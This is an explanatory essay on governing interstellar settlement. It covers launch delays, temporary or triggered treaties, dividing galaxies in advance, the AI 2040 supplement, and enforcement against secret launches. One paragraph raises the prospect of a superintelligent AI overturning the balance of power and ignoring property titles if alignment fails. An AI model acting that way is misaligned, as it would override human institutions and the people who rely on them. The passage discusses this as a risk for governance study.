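No treaty limits who may send a probe to another star or how much material it may use. *One Small Step* (Federation of American Scientists, 2023) finds that if two groups claim the same site, neither has a legal system it could use to press its case, and nothing would stop the dispute from turning into armed conflict.

Larger projects make the dispute over extracted material more serious. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would turn half of Mercury into solar collectors. If material belongs to whoever extracts it, a company could own half a planet without anyone claiming territory.

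At other stars, the same reading would encourage a race, because nobody could reserve a star in advance but whoever reached it first could take it apart and own the pieces. Settlers race for a similar reason in Hanson's model, where they can't secure an oasis before they land. A rule meant to prevent land grabs could reward speed unless states added a way to share out stars before anyone arrived.

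### A delay on interstellar launches

The simplest proposal is to forbid launches until people agree on rules. *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that whoever gets to space first will probably make serious moral mistakes, so superintelligent AI philosophers should spend a long time working out what is worth building before anyone goes. By Ord's figures, a thousand-year delay would put only about 0.00002% of the galaxies out of reach.

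The ban could exempt craft that can't found a colony. Haqq-Misra mentions Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to use a laser to push hundreds or thousands of tiny probes towards another star. Probes that fly past a star and send back pictures would not start a race for territory. The ban would need to cover any craft that could stop and build an industry, and everyone able to launch one would have to accept the ban or be prevented from launching.

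A breach would be easy to notice now, because a single fusion probe would take more energy than humanity uses in two years. It would be much harder to notice once a Dyson swarm existed. The AI Futures Project's plan for AI chips could tolerate inspectors missing 1.5% of the chips for about a decade, but the owners of a hidden 1.5% of a complete swarm and its launchers would need about 17 days to launch fusion probes to every galaxy within the probes' range. Inspectors would therefore have to control the swarm from the start.

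### Temporary rules and triggers

Forethought recommends putting off decisions about space where possible, and making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Time limits would reduce the damage from a bad rule, but a good rule could also lapse, as New START did. A treaty that came up for renewal every ten years, with a 90% chance of being renewed each time, would have only a 39% chance of lasting a century.

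The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens when it passes. If a ban on launches ends when talks fail, a power that wants to launch can refuse to renew it. If the ban continues until the parties agree on something better, the same power has a reason to negotiate, though it might leave the treaty instead.

Another of Forethought's proposals is for states to accept terms now that would take effect only when an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached a certain size. Such an agreement could be easier to sign because nobody would have to give up anything yet. The parties would also have to agree that the trigger had occurred, and the size of an industry is easier to measure than a speed-up in AI research.

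A trigger based on the space industry's size could give very different amounts of warning, depending on how fast the industry grows. The Federation of American Scientists put the industry at $350 billion and thought it could pass $1 trillion by 2040, which implies growth of about 6% a year. The table shows how long the industry would take to grow a hundredfold from a trigger of $1 trillion, to roughly the size of today's world economy.

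| Growth of the space economy | Time from trigger to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|
| About 6% a year | 75 years |
| Eightyfold every four years, as in Stone's estimate for a solar swarm | 4 years |
| Doubling every month | 7 months |

The Law of the Sea Convention took nine years to negotiate. In the two faster cases, a trigger that only started talks, like the one in the Moon Agreement, would come too late. The trigger would have to bring into force terms that had already been agreed.

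### Dividing space in advance

If everyone respected a division of the galaxies, nobody would gain territory by arriving first. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* lists allocating property in advance as one possible approach, and there is a famous precedent on Earth.

*Carving up the future* describes how Spain and Portugal signed a treaty dividing the non-Christian world between them within 15 months of Columbus's return from the Americas in March 1493. They had no maps of the new lands, and Columbus still thought he had reached Asia, but the line they drew is why Brazilians speak Portuguese.

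The treaty shows that rivals can divide territory quickly, before they know what it contains. But the people already living there had no say in it. France, England and the Netherlands didn't accept the division, and later founded American colonies. A division of the galaxies between Washington and Beijing could fail in the same way if other groups became able to launch probes.

The most detailed recent proposal is the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project lists under "Speculative Analysis". The main scenario leaves out the subject because of concern, according to Astral Codex Ten, that descriptions of auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. In the supplement, superintelligent AIs help governments plan the settlement of space after 2040, and delegates negotiate a treaty for the cosmos.

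People would receive claims to resources in space and could later sell those claims. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* describes two safeguards considered in the supplement. Owners might have to wait before selling, although the supplement finds this somewhat paternalistic. The treaty might also release the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

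Such stages would leave room to correct mistakes. If each interval were ten times as long as the one before, people would have distributed 60% after a million years and lost very few galaxies. But the ninth share would come after a billion years and the tenth after ten billion, and about a fifth of the galaxies would already be out of reach by the ninth. A schedule that ended within a million years would avoid nearly all of this loss.

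The treaty would also protect basic rights everywhere, including freedom from torture and slavery. Defining these rights for unfamiliar kinds of mind is difficult and would probably require help from advanced AI. The suggested way to enforce property rights is to put a nightwatchman AI on every probe.

The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who must agree | How others would notice a breach |
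|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Launches of craft that could found colonies | Everyone able to launch one | By monitoring launchers and large energy supplies |
| Temporary rules | Whatever the parties choose, until a set date | The parties, again at each renewal | Depends on the rule |
| Trigger | Nothing until the trigger, then the agreed terms | Powers with large AI or space industries | By monitoring AI research and industrial growth |
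| Division in advance | Taking another owner's share | Everyone able to reach the shares | Quickly near home, millions of years late in distant galaxies |
| AI 2040 supplement | Seizing others' property and violating basic rights | Delegates to a treaty, with AI advice | Through the AI on each probe |

Only the last of these proposals does much about settlers who stay within their own territory but mistreat its inhabitants. Most also offer little guidance on how settlers should use what they own, though Sandberg warned that settlers might lose far more by using resources too early than by burning fuel.

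### Who would get the galaxies?

Twenty billion galaxies shared equally among eight billion people would come to two and a half each. An auction would instead divide them according to wealth. If all the galaxies together sold for as much as all the world's assets, an assumption made in one online estimate, each would cost about $25,000. Somebody with $60,000, roughly the average wealth per person, could buy two, while somebody with $100 billion could buy four million. But if galaxies sold too cheaply, according to the same source, whoever held power a thousand years later might declare the auction unfair and cancel the sales.

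*AI 2040*'s division starts more evenly, but *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that unrestricted sales could soon undo this. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The essay suggests forbidding the sale of space resources that determine how long a person can live, just as people can't sell themselves into slavery.

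The essay also suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light years now and leaving each later shell of the same thickness to a future competition or civic process. The first round would cover almost none of the reachable universe. But there would be more than 16 million shells, and settlers travelling near light speed would reach a new one about every thousand years, so the process would have to work reliably for billions of years. A reader pointed out that people might win extra shares by copying themselves. The author proposed treating all copies of a person as one owner.

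Planning a division can also cause some of the competition it is meant to prevent. If people expect their wealth or bargaining power on a certain date to determine their permanent share, they will compete for both before that date, and may oppose safety measures that slow them down. The essay acknowledges that the supplement identifies this danger, but argues that the supplement's own plan would create it by letting people buy territory in space with wealth acquired before advanced AI. Allocating only a small share at first would reduce this competition.

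Another critic feared that a deal with China would protect a dictator's power over as many as 10<sup>52</sup> future people. A treaty that only divided territory would not protect those people. Enforcing basic rights inside each power's share could help, but a government that wanted total control at home would have the most reason to refuse.

### Could early rules lock in mistakes?

People today know even less about distant galaxies than the negotiators of 1494 knew about the lands they were dividing, so *Carving up the future* recommends deciding as little as possible about the final outcome. Negotiators could focus on fair procedures and a minimum standard that nearly everyone would accept. The essay's examples of what this standard could rule out include immortal sadistic dictators and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering.

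This is a good answer to the fear of choosing the wrong goal, but a weaker one to the fear of giving too much power to whoever interprets the rules. A ban on "stagnant monoculture", another of the essay's examples, would require somebody to decide when a culture was stagnant. A short ban on launches needs much less interpretation, so it is safer to adopt early.

### Would states, or AIs, respect the rules?

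Any agreement needs enough support from the powerful to survive. According to Sandler, the existing space treaties are the only rules that all spacefaring nations consistently observe, even though none would accept supervision by a higher authority. This gives some reason for hope, and it favours building on the Outer Space Treaty where possible, since states already treat it as binding. But states have so far found it easy to keep their promise not to claim the Moon, because nobody could make much use of it. Their good record is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if a breach could win them most of the Solar System.

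Offering something in return can make compliance more attractive. O'Brien proposes a bargain for space mining in which companies get property rights in exchange for accepting public obligations. The powers could similarly offer secure shares of space to those who accept inspections. A state that expected to win everything by force would still refuse, which is another reason to make the offer before the winner is obvious.

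*On owning galaxies* raises a more basic objection. Property rights depend on someone having the power to enforce them, and a superintelligent AI would overturn the present balance of power. To such an AI, a title to a galaxy might be just an entry in an old government database. If the essay is right, no treaty about space can make up for a failure to align AI. The supplement assumes that alignment succeeds, since the settlement it describes begins only after people have built AI they can trust.

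### Could one secret launch be enough?

A secret launch would not necessarily ruin an agreement. Suppose a small group sends a probe to Andromeda at 80% of light speed, and everyone else notices only a century later. The others could send a probe at 99% of light speed, which would get there first and have almost 600,000 years to prepare for the slower one. If both probes flew at the same speed, the small group's would arrive a century ahead, and the group might keep Andromeda. The others could still reach nearly all the remaining galaxies first.

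They would need to agree beforehand on who would respond and what would happen to the territory. Otherwise, a false alarm could start the race they had promised to avoid. A quick response also can't help much against a group that wants to destroy everything, because a single colony could do so if it were able to trigger vacuum decay. The agreement would then have to stop every launch.

### Is it too early to negotiate?

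80,000 Hours thinks early work on space governance could make an irreversible mistake less likely, but finds it much less clear how to make a really important difference there than in some of its other top recommended areas. Critics say agreements made now may not survive the arrival of advanced AI. One reader of the supplement asked why the delegates wouldn't have their AIs work out what an ideal civilisation looks like before negotiating. One of the supplement's authors agreed that people should mostly leave such questions to AI by then, but warned that making AI good enough at philosophy might be very hard.

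This is a strong reason to leave the division of distant galaxies until later, but a weaker reason to put off rules for the Solar System. A country or company might seize resources there and make a temporary lead permanent, as Forethought warns, before anyone had AI good enough to advise on a cosmic treaty. Early rules would also face less opposition, because few companies or armed forces yet depend on acting without restrictions in space.

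An agreement can be drafted before governments are ready to sign it. Governments under pressure tend to use whatever text is available. *Carving up the future* cites the first Geneva Convention, which grew out of a Swiss businessman's book about the aftermath of a battle. Five people formed a committee to take up the book's proposals and organised an international conference.

Some rules may not need a treaty at first. A commenter on *Space governance problem profile* argued that SpaceX is likely to dominate early settlement of the Moon and Mars, so influencing a few companies could achieve more than shaping European rules on space resources. SpaceX already needs a US licence to launch, and the American government could add a condition that no craft able to found a colony may leave the Solar System. The condition would not bind China, and a later president could remove it, but it would give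 the two countries a working rule to negotiate over.
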